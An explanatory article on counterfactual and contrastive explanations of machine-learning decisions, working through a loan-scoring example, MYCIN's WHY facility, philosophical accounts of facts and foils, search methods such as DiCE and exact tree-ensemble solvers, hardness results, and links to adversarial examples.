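# Counterfactual and justificatory explanations of machine learning decisions

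## What it means to explain a decision by its alternatives

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past cases. Organisations use these models to grant or refuse credit, label images and choose what a robot or program does next. Many models contain millions of interacting numbers, so a person can't tell why a model gave a particular output by reading it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain individual decisions, and many of the methods use the alternatives to a decision to explain it. A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have to differ for the model to give a specified different outcome. A *contrastive explanation* explains why the model gave one outcome rather than another. A *justification* gives reasons that support an outcome, which may or may not be what produced it.

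### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

s = 0.4·I − 0.6·D − 0.7

where I is yearly income and D is existing debt, both in units of £10,000. The model approves the loan when s is at least 0. One applicant earns £30,000 and owes £15,000, so I = 3, D = 1.5 and s = 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.4. The model refuses.

The lender can truthfully answer the applicant's "why?" in several ways. It could say that income added 1.2 to the score, while debt subtracted 0.9 and the constant subtracted 0.7. Even in a model this small, which feature weighed most depends on how weight is measured. Income made a larger contribution than debt, but £10,000 of debt moves the score more than £10,000 of income does.

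The lender could instead describe what would have changed the outcome. With an income of £40,000 and the same debt, the score would have been exactly 0 and the model would have approved the application. It would also have approved the application with the present income and a debt of about £8,300.

An applicant may ask why the model refused rather than approved the application. With only two possible outcomes, the answer is close to the counterfactual explanation. With a third outcome, the two can differ because the answer depends on which alternative the applicant has in mind. If the lender sent every score from −0.3 up to 0 to a human underwriter, a £2,500 shortfall in income would explain why the applicant was refused rather than referred, while a £10,000 shortfall would still explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved.

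The lender could instead justify the refusal by saying that people who owe half their yearly income often fall behind on repayments. That may be a good reason, but the formula doesn't include the ratio of debt to income.

### Terms for judging an answer

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines a classifier as a function that maps every possible instance to one of two or more classes, with at least one instance in each class. An instance is a full set of values, one for each feature. For the loan, the features are income (I) and debt (D), and the classes are "approve" and "refuse". The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the outcome switches, here the line 0.4·I − 0.6·D = 0.7. The *fact* is the model's outcome, and the *foil* is the rejected outcome it is compared with in the question.

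A proposed change has *validity* if it alters the model's outcome. Raising the applicant's income to £35,000 lacks validity because the score would still be negative, at −0.2. Raising it to £60,000 is valid but lacks *minimality*, which requires that no smaller change would have altered the outcome. Which change is smaller depends on how size is measured. Paying off £6,700 of debt involves less money than earning another £10,000 a year, but some people would find it harder.

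Amgoud and Cooper also separate two strengths of validity that ordinary speech does not distinguish. Weak validity requires only that putting the new value into this applicant's file changes the class. Strong validity requires that every instance with that value falls outside the original class. An income of £40,000 is weakly but not strongly valid, because someone who earns £40,000 and owes £30,000 scores −0.9 and is refused. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can return an answer for every case if its answers must be strongly valid and use only values that the original instance lacks. "With £40,000 you would have got the loan" is therefore true of one applicant with one level of debt, not of applicants in general.

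An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour, rather than merely convincing people. Its *simulatability* is how well an observer who has it can predict the model's outcomes on related inputs. Someone who knows only the £40,000 sentence might expect the model to approve anyone on £45,000 and refuse anyone on £35,000. But it refuses the first if they owe £20,000 (s = −0.1) and approves the second if they owe £5,000 (s = 0.4). So a true statement about the model can be a poor guide to its other decisions. A false one can also be a good guide. Among ordinary applicants, the ratio of debt to income may track the score quite closely, and an observer who thought the model used the ratio would then predict well even though it doesn't. Prediction tests reveal unfaithful explanations only when they include cases where the offered reason and the real one lead to different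 outcomes.

### "Why" and "why not" in expert systems

Programs answered such questions long before anyone fitted large neural networks. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used if-then rules obtained from medical experts to advise physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project by its developers, traces the explanation facility to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language. The group then built a translator that put the rules into English, and Randall Davis turned the command into WHY. A physician could repeat WHY to move up from one goal to the next, and use a second command, HOW, to move back down to the evidence.

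*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays what it has already established about the organism's shape, staining and oxygen use, and then the rule by which a "no" would point strongly to one family of bacteria. Physicians could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. To answer such questions, Scott and colleagues had the program report what prevented it from using the rules that would have led to the rejected conclusion. The University of Texas at Austin's *Explanation*, a short note on the related system EMYCIN, describes the procedure as finding the rules whose conclusion matches the rejected answer and reporting the first condition that fails.

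One MYCIN rule concludes that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is gram-negative (a staining result) and round. For a gram-negative rod, the first condition to fail is shape, so the recipe gives shape as the answer to "why not *Neisseria*?" This answer is contrastive but not quite counterfactual. In general, a later condition may also fail, so that correcting the first would not change the conclusion, and another rule might conclude *Neisseria* from different conditions.

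MYCIN's rules let it explain its reasoning faithfully with almost no extra work, but the rules did not include reasons to believe them. The developers' history calls this missing information "support knowledge", meaning the mechanism or association that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout attributed its absence to how people write software. Programmers use this knowledge while writing a program but leave it out of the code, so translating the code or its execution trace into English can show what the program did but not why that was reasonable.

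### Facts and foils

The terms "fact" and "foil" come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. His 1990 article *Contrastive Explanation* defends the view that to explain something is to give its causes, against the rival view that to explain it is to give a reason for believing that it happened. For example, a star's speed of recession explains the red-shift in its light, but the red-shift does not explain the recession, even though it is a large part of the evidence for it.

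An event has many causes, and most of them don't explain it to the person asking. To explain a famine in India, a peasant may cite the drought, while a World Health Organization official may cite the government's failure to store food. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that the two are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

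David Lewis had already proposed a test for explanations of why E happened rather than F. The explanation has to name something that helped to bring E about, and that would have played no part in bringing about F if F had happened instead. An invitation from Monash University passes this test as an explanation of why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, in which case it could hardly explain the choice. Lipton instead requires a cause of the fact (E) that has no counterpart in the case of the foil (F). On this model, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of the disease, only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

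The difference model gives several explanations for the one loan refusal. A neighbour who earns £40,000 and owes £15,000 gets a loan, and the difference is income. Another, who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, also gets one, and the difference is debt. A third earns £50,000 and owes £20,000, which gives a score of 0.1. Relative to the applicant, this neighbour gains 0.8 from higher income and loses 0.3 through larger debt. Lipton lists such opposing differences among the problems that the model leaves open, but an explicit formula at least makes them measurable.

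Comparing two real applicants differs from comparing one applicant's refusal with an approval that never happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a later paper under Lipton's title, phrases the first comparison as "why P but Q?" and the second as "why P rather than Q?" Lipton thinks people usually want to know the second, and that they bring up Jones mainly to find out about Smith. But the second question is awkward, because answering it means working back from a different result to what would have been different earlier. If a runner had not won a race, any number of earlier things might have been different. A classifier removes some of the mystery, since anyone with access can run it on any input, but the question still has no single answer. Endlessly many combinations of income and debt would lead to approval, so an explanation needs some way of choosing one.

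*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019) brought this philosophy, along with much psychology, to computer scientists. The review draws on a survey of more than 250 publications and reports four main findings. People explain an event relative to a foil. They select one or two causes and do not expect the complete set. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than those that cite probabilities. They tailor their explanations to what they think the listener already believes.

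Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation of "beetle" would also have to cover eyes, wings and the missing stinger. Contrastive explanations can therefore be shorter, but the explainer has to know the foil, which people often leave unstated. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving it shut, but useless if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, which the heat would have explained equally well. Miller notes that this literature uses "counterfactual" both for an alternative to the cause and for an alternative to the effect, and reserves the word for the first. In the loan case, the £40,000 income is the counterfactual and approval is the foil.

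Van Bouwel and Weber, whose objection Miller reports, hold that some why-questions have no foil and ask only about a plain fact. On their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity, and a good answer traces an unbroken causal chain. Gijsbers (2018) took up the same dispute. It matters little for a rejected loan applicant, because the foil is obvious, but it matters more for an auditor who wants to know how the model works in general and has no particular alternative outcome in mind.

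### From a test of knowledge to a statement about a model

The present form of counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was written with European data-protection law in mind and borrows from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally held that a person S knows a proposition p if p is true, S believes it and S has a good reason to believe it. Critics found this too weak, and some added a condition called *sensitivity*: "If p were false, S would not believe that p." This means that S must not believe p in the nearest possible world where p is false.

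Wachter and colleagues changed one letter of "If p were false, S would not believe p" to get "If q were false, S would not believe p." The original ties a belief to the truth of what S believes, and so helps to tell knowledge from a lucky guess. The adapted version ties the belief to some other fact, q, on which it happens to depend, whether or not p is true. In the lending case, S is the lender's model, p is the verdict "refuse" and q is the fact that the applicant earns £30,000. (A model's "belief" here is just its output.) They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned outcome p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had taken certain other values, with all the rest constant. They settle the indeterminacy that troubled Lipton by preferring the closest world in which the model returns p′, meaning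 the one that changes the values as little as possible.

A person needs very little technical knowledge to understand a counterfactual explanation, because it describes how the decision depends on outside facts such as income, without describing the model's internal logic. Counterfactuals can also explain more than MYCIN's rules could. If a program itself judged an organism's shape from a photograph, a printed rule would show only that the shape was "round", whereas a counterfactual could in principle describe how the photograph would have to differ for the decision to change.

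However, each counterfactual covers only part of what the decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves somebody's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision. Similarly, the £40,000 counterfactual in the loan example does not mention debt, yet with no debt the applicant would have scored 0.5 and got the loan on their present income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, although no short list will cover every dependence in a large model.

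### Explanation and justification

Miller takes two definitions from Biran and Cotton's 2017 survey of explanation in machine learning. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how the model reached it. Lipton draws much the same distinction between the cause of an event and a reason to believe it happened.

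Suppose the lender is right that people who owe half their income often fall behind. A second applicant, who earns £100,000 and owes £50,000, has the same ratio of debt to income as the first but scores 4 − 3 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the model approves the application. If the ratio had determined the decisions, both applicants would have had the same result. The lender's remark therefore doesn't explain how the model decided, even if it is true of borrowers.

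A counterfactual can also be correct without justifying the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who finds a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. Suppose the lender refits its formula on a sample that is unrepresentative by chance, and the new version adds 0.5 for that star sign. "Had you been a Capricorn, the model would have approved" is now correct, since −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. Being a Capricorn is no reason to lend someone money, but the applicant, or anyone checking the lender, would want to know that the model counts it. A sensible-sounding explanation about debt ratios would have hidden this.

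Justifications are still useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) used knowledge of the subject to generate justifications in ordinary language for people with no training in machine learning. In their experiment, the justifications significantly improved people's ability to judge whether a prediction was accurate, and people were more satisfied with them. People who rely on a prediction need reasons that bear on the world, and the experiment suggests that such reasons can be supplied. But good reasons that the model never used could help someone judge whether a prediction is right without showing what produced it. Miller also notes that a designer who wants to build trust may prefer a convincing explanation to a more likely one. An applicant who wants to know what the model did cannot tell from the wording alone which kind the lender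 has supplied.

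## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

The loan model has only two features, so a person can work out by hand the smallest change that would reverse its decision. A model with fifty features and thousands of weights requires a search procedure, which needs a definition of "small".

### The search objective

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the known answers for past cases. Wachter and colleagues use the same machinery but hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the altered input x′ that minimises

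λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalises missing the target. The distance d(x, x′) penalises straying from the original input, and λ sets how much the first penalty counts against the second. When λ is small, the best answer is to leave the input alone. The search therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

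Suppose that only income can change in the loan example, that distance is the change in income in units of £10,000, and that the target score is 0.1, just above the threshold of 0. For any λ up to 2.5, the minimum is at the applicant's current income of £30,000. At λ = 5 it is at £36,250, and the applicant would still be refused. At λ = 12.5 it reaches £40,000 and the decision changes. As λ rises further, the minimum approaches £42,500, where the score is 0.1 and the applicant earns more than approval requires.

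A search on a neural network can have many local minima, which are inputs that no small adjustment improves but that may be far from the best answer. Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other minima as alternative explanations.

### How the distance picks the explanation

The applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000, could reach the decision boundary by raising income to £40,000 or by cutting debt to about £8,333. The nearest point on the boundary by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance changes both, with an income of about £33,077 and a debt of about £10,385.

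Wachter and colleagues recommend the L1 or "Manhattan" distance, which adds up the changes in the separate features. They divide each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £35,000, £45,000 and £500,000, the median is £35,000 and the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation is about £188,000, almost entirely because of the applicant who earns £500,000. Dividing a change by the feature's MAD makes the change count for less if the feature varies a lot between people, and a few extreme values have little effect on the result.

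With a MAD of 1 for income and 0.5 for debt (again in units of £10,000), the income change has a distance of 1.0 and the debt change a distance of 0.67/0.5 = 1.33, so the explanation is "you would have got the loan with an income of £40,000". If both MADs are 1, the debt change has a distance of only 0.67, and the explanation becomes "you would have got the loan with a debt of £8,333". The explanation changes only because the spread of debts among the other people in the data is different, since the model and the applicant are the same in both cases.

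L1 distance tends to produce explanations that change few features. With MADs of 1 and 0.5, closing half the gap through income and half through debt would have a distance of 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, which lies between the distances for changing income alone and changing debt alone. In a linear model, a mixed change never has a smaller L1 distance than the best single-feature change, so the smallest change alters only one feature unless that feature reaches a limit. With squared distance, each further £1,000 of change in the same feature adds more than the last, so spreading the change over several features keeps the total down.

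### Law-school grades

Wachter and colleagues tried three distance measures on a small neural network (941 weights) that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). Models trained on these data tend to show bias against black students. For each of five students, they searched for the nearest input with a predicted score of 0, which is the average on the network's scale.

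The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. With unweighted squared Euclidean distance, the search returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. Limiting the values to between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative numbers but still allowed fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. For both black students, the closer result was the one in which they were white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on their race.

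The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same network, which supports the warning about such counterfactuals.

Fixing race also exposed a problem with the distance. Much of the required change had come from race when it could take any value. Once race was fixed, the search proposed a GPA of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. GPAs cover a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so an unweighted distance treats even an absurd change in GPA as small. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation brought the proposed GPAs to between 2.6 and 3.5. The MAD-weighted L1 distance left every student's GPA unchanged. For one of the black students, the resulting explanation was that the predicted grade would have been average if the LSAT score had been 33.5 instead of 28 "and you were 'white'".

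### Several answers at once

A person who can't raise their income gets little from the £40,000 explanation, and random restarts may keep finding it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for k counterfactuals together and rewards them for differing. It minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

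over the counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ. The first two terms do the same jobs as those in the earlier objective. The third uses a table of similarities K, whose entry for any pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). The determinant of this table, det(K), is a single number that is 0 when two of the counterfactuals are identical and gets closer to 1 as they all move apart.

For two counterfactuals with similarity a, the determinant is 1 − a². DiCE averages the distance over the features. With MADs of 1 and 0.5, the distance between the income-only and debt-only answers to the loan refusal is 1.17, so a is 0.46 and the determinant is 0.79. Two answers that propose incomes of £40,000 and £41,000 have a distance of 0.05 and a determinant of 0.09. The reward is therefore much larger for the pair with different remedies.

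Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared error with a *hinge loss*. If the desired class is 1, a squared error keeps pushing the predicted probability towards 1, although a probability just over 0.5 is enough to change the decision. The hinge loss falls to zero once the model's raw score reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73. For categorical features such as occupation, they count any change as a distance of 1. After the search, an optional step restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the model still predicts the desired class.

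DiCE was tested on neural networks for four datasets, covering income, bail and two kinds of credit, with 500 cases from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when ten were requested per case. Methods without the diversity term did worse as the number requested rose. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next-best method were duplicates or invalid. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input.

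Mothilal and colleagues then used a simple program to stand in for a person shown the counterfactuals. The program had the original input and at most ten counterfactuals, and it gave each new case the outcome of the nearest of these examples. It predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as accurately as LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the original input. This suggests that a few varied counterfactuals reveal much about the local decision boundary, though people may not generalise from them as systematically as the program did.

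### Exact solvers

Gradient-based searches can stop at a change that alters the decision but is not the smallest one that would, and the person who receives the explanation cannot tell. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, add that the result can depend on where the search starts, so the same applicant might get different advice on different runs. They and others use solvers that prove the change they find is the smallest.

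Linear models are the easiest case. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) turns the search into an integer programme, a problem in which a solver chooses from a grid of permitted changes. The solver either finds the smallest combination that changes the decision or proves that none exists. If the loan applicant could raise their income by at most £5,000 and pay off at most £2,000, the score could rise by only 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32. The applicant needs 0.4, so no permitted change would be enough. A heuristic search might also find no solution, but it could not prove that none exists.

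Tree ensembles are harder because their scores have no useful gradient. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above £38,000, and an ensemble adds up the votes of many trees. An applicant on £30,000 gets the same result on that test as one on £37,999, so the total score moves in jumps. Parmentier and Vidal use variables that record which branch the altered input takes in each tree. Constraints keep the branches consistent, so that income can't be above £38,000 in one tree and below £35,000 in another, and another constraint makes the desired class win the vote. The solver then minimises the distance between the original and altered inputs, discarding groups of combinations once it has proved that none of them can beat the best answer so far. It took a few seconds on datasets with more than fifty features and ensembles of hundreds of trees.

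Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, divide each numerical feature's range into intervals at the trees' thresholds. This loses nothing, because moving a value within an interval never changes the ensemble's output. On ensembles of 100 trees in which each tree contributes graded confidence scores, their solver's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for Parmentier and Vidal's formulation. When each tree casts a single vote for one class, a solver for logical satisfiability was usually faster still. Khouna and colleagues also cite earlier results in which explanations found by heuristics required more than ten times the necessary change.

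A lender that has to explain thousands of decisions can do much of the computation in advance. In *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), Khouna, Ferry and Vidal compress an ensemble into a set of labelled boxes that together cover every possible input. The nearest counterfactual is then the nearest point in any box with a different label. After one round of preprocessing, finding each exact counterfactual takes milliseconds.

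All these guarantees hold only for the chosen distance. An exact solver would return the £40,000 answer with one set of MADs and the £8,333 answer with the other, and prove each optimal.

A prediction may have more than one closest counterfactual. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) measured distance by the number of features changed and tried to list every closest counterfactual for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles. For 428 predictions, the list was still incomplete after five minutes. The rest had a median of 19 closest counterfactuals and a maximum of 17,697.

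Ignatiev and colleagues propose a different kind of answer, which lists the features to change, their new values, and the other features that must stay as they are. Their solver proves that the new outcome holds whatever values the remaining features take. In the loan example, the answer would be "raise income to £40,000 and keep debt at £15,000". The debt condition is needed because the model would still refuse someone who earned £40,000 but owed more than £15,000. The method averaged about two seconds for tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for neural networks, but those networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 trainable parameters.

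### Searching by queries alone

Exact solvers require access to the model's structure, and gradient methods require its derivatives. An outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the outcomes. Growing Spheres, which Laugel and colleagues introduced in 2017, works under this restriction. It samples random points in a small ball around the input and shrinks the ball if any of them has a different outcome. It then samples in successively larger rings until the outcome changes, and finally tries to restore individual features to their original values.

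For the loan applicant, the straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.55. If the rings were 0.1 wide, the first approval would appear between 0.5 and 0.6. That point would change both income and debt, and returning either to its original value would bring back the refusal. In a model with many features, nearly every random point differs from the original in all of them, so the final step has many changes to undo.

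Ignatiev and colleagues compared their solver with three other methods on the same 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. They ran DiCE with random sampling instead of gradients. The table gives the number of valid answers and the average number of features they changed.

| Method | Valid, tree ensembles | Features changed | Valid, neural networks | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues' solver | 3,755 | 2.0 | 3,755 | 2.1 |
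| DiCE, random sampling | 3,754 | 2.3 | 3,755 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 3,692 | 9.8 |
| L1 search of 2017 | 3,461 | 20.6 | 3,357 | 20.1 |

The result for the L1 search is surprising because Wachter and colleagues chose that distance to keep the number of changes small. The datasets had an average of 27 features, so the search changed most of them. The software may be the reason. It starts from another case in the data, which probably differs from the original in nearly every feature, and a value that returns almost to its original level still counts as changed. The software also targets a probability of 1, which Mothilal and colleagues' hinge loss was meant to avoid. The mathematical argument for few changes applies to the true minimum, which a numerical search may not reach. Ignatiev and colleagues caution against reading their figures as a general ranking, because the methods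 minimise different things.

Their own solver guarantees only that no feature can be removed from the set of changes without undoing the new decision. A different, smaller set may exist, and DiCE found one for about 13% of the tree predictions and 20% of the network predictions. Random sampling can therefore do very well, but it can't prove that a set is the smallest.

### How hard the search can get

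Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. They believe, but have not proved, that no such algorithm exists for a large family of problems called NP-hard. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results for counterfactuals. Finding the nearest counterfactual is tractable for a single linear classifier or decision tree. It is NP-hard for ensembles of either, and for neural networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous inputs, the problem is tractable with Euclidean distance but NP-hard with L1 distance.

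Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal answer for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models with yes/no inputs. An efficient algorithm can't even guarantee an objective value within an exponentially large factor of the minimum.

Their proofs translate 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a model. The goal of the puzzle is to set true/false variables so that every clause in a formula holds. A network with one hidden layer can count the clauses that a given setting violates, so an input that produces an output of 0 solves the puzzle. A search that reliably found such an input whenever one existed would therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. In these cases, it is hard to find any valid counterfactual, even one far from the original input.

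These are worst-case results, so solvers can still finish in seconds on ordinary credit data, but nobody can guarantee that speed for every model. The results also assume discrete inputs, and Artelt and colleagues describe models with continuous features as largely unexplored. For many applications, they recommend looking for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one. That seems acceptable when the explanation is meant to illustrate how a model behaves, but less so when an applicant will spend years following the advice, since a needlessly large change could waste a great deal of their time and effort.

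### Comparing the methods

Researchers who introduce a method usually test it on data, models and measures they chose themselves. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts 14 methods and 18 datasets into one framework with common models and measures, and found that no method was best overall.

Among methods that explain individual classifications, CCHVAE and PPCEF, which use a learned model of the data, produced realistic counterfactuals that almost always changed the classification. CADEX, which adapts techniques for fooling classifiers, found the closest counterfactuals, but they were less realistic. DiCE changed the fewest features, in line with Ignatiev and colleagues' results. Average running times ranged from 12 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP.

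Furman and colleagues conclude that the 2017 search "dominates" when the model predicts a number instead of a class, but they compared it with only one other method there, CEARM. The two came about equally close to the target, but the 2017 search took 7.4 seconds to CEARM's 69.5 and produced more realistic inputs. The main comparison of classification methods does not include the 2017 search. The benchmark also ranks methods against each other without measuring how far each is from the smallest possible change, so even the closest counterfactuals in it could change the input more than necessary.

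Some of the 14 methods look for one change that would work for everyone. AReS, which searches for a fixed rule of this kind, succeeded in only 17% of cases on a census dataset of incomes. GLANCE did much better by dividing people into groups and finding a change for each, though its changes produced less realistic inputs for people at the edge of a group.

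## Changes a person could make: realism, action and cause

Attackers also search for the smallest change that alters a model's decision. The result is an *adversarial example*, an input that resembles real data but that the model gets wrong, such as an image of a turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle. People often can't see any difference between the original image and the altered one. Wachter and colleagues adapted their search for counterfactuals from this research and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

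A change that would get a loan applicant approved only by exploiting an error in the lender's model is poor advice. Researchers have therefore tried to restrict the search for counterfactuals to realistic cases and to changes a person could make, and to account for how changing one feature affects others.

### One search, two uses

On the loan model, an attack and a counterfactual search can find exactly the same point. DeepFool, a well-known attack, changes the input x by

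−f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the score and ∇f(x) lists how fast the score rises with each feature, here 0.4 for income and −0.6 for debt. The denominator is the sum of their squares, 0.52. For the refused applicant, the formula adds £3,077 to income and takes £4,615 off debt, which leads to the same point as the counterfactual search with straight-line distance.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) proves that the 2017 search gives the same answer as DeepFool and one other attack if the model is locally linear and the settings match. On neural networks trained on income and bail data, the search and the two attacks ranked the features' changes in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. These tests let every feature change,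 so they do not cover methods that limit changes to what people can do.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples still differ by definition. An input is an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it, whereas the model may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. If a classifier labels every handwritten digit correctly, the nearest image to a 3 that it labels "9" really is a 9, so the model has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben adds, as a lesser difference, that a counterfactual must be the closest such input, while an attacker only needs one that is close enough. A counterfactual that isn't the closest might include an unnecessary change, such as to the applicant's sex, which the applicant would then mistake for a cause of the refusal.

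Browne and Swift hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically identical and differ in whether the features mean anything to people. A person can make sense of an extra £10,000 of income, but not of small changes to hundreds of pixels. Freiesleben replies that researchers also study attacks on loan data, where every feature has a meaning. If a lender's model gives higher scores to applicants with more pets and the lender never checks, an applicant could get a loan by claiming two more pets than they have.

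Freiesleben's test of misclassification seems more useful because it depends on whether the new outcome would be correct. Anyone can judge that for an image of a digit by looking at it. Judging it for a loan requires knowing whether the altered applicant would repay, which the search for a counterfactual can't establish.

Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One explanation is that training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest input with a different label is probably unlike anything in the training data. If so, restricting the search to realistic inputs should avoid many adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Freiesleben describes, instead attribute adversarial examples to fragile patterns that do predict the label but that people don't use. In that case, an adversarial example could explain the model faithfully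 and still be useless as advice.

### Staying close to real cases

*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that enforce realism by keeping each feature within its permitted range, looking for inputs in well-populated regions of the data, or choosing actual or typical cases.

CCHVAE, one of the more realistic methods in Furman and colleagues' benchmark, uses a generative model. An encoder compresses each record into a short code, and a decoder turns codes back into records. CCHVAE looks for the smallest change to a record's code that gives the decoded record a different outcome. Because the decoder has learned from real records, its outputs tend to resemble them. But realism alone doesn't distinguish good advice from an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that CCHVAE has the same objective as an attack that produces "natural" adversarial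 examples, provided that both use the same networks and no features are held fixed. On the two neural networks, the rank correlations between these methods were 0.98 and 1.00.

A realistic case may also be out of reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant whom a lender tells to double their salary. People with that salary exist, but the applicant might first need to acquire new skills. FACE therefore looks for a path through real cases. It links training cases that are close together and gives each link the length

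wᵢⱼ = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where the second factor is the distance between the two cases and p is the estimated density of the data halfway between them. Links through sparse regions are therefore longer. Suppose one approved case is a single step of 1.5 units away, across a region with a density of 0.1. Another is two steps of 1 unit away, through regions with a density of 0.5. The first path has a length of 1.5 × 2.30 = 3.45 and the second 2 × 0.69 = 1.39, so FACE chooses the second.

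The user can delete links that they couldn't or wouldn't follow, such as those that involve a divorce, and can require the final case to have a high predicted probability of approval. An algorithm then finds the shortest remaining path.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on an artificial dataset and on two handwritten zeros, which it turned into eights through a series of real images. Large datasets are a practical problem because a table of links between all pairs of cases grows with the square of the number of cases. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports using only a sample of the data for this reason. The reasoning also has a gap, because each case in ordinary lending data is a different person. A path therefore shows that people exist at every stage, but not that anyone has moved from one stage to the next. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations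 Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) still builds on FACE, but describes the link between paths and actionability as a hypothesis.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) instead use paths to detect counterfactuals that exist only because of a quirk in the model. They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a training case that the model correctly places in the same class. A random forest trained on few cases may have a small pocket labelled "approve" inside a region labelled "refuse", with no approved applicant in the pocket. A search for counterfactuals could easily land there, but the training data don't support the approval.

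To measure the risk, Laugel and colleagues drew a ball around each test case, extending to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. They sampled points inside the ball and, for those in the other class, checked whether a chain of small steps connected each one to a real case. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure was for data on reoffending, where an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. They then ran three search methods on the cases most at risk. The methods returned justified counterfactuals 63% to 100% of the time, and at least 94% of the time on the reoffending data, so actual searches went wrong less often than the first test might suggest.

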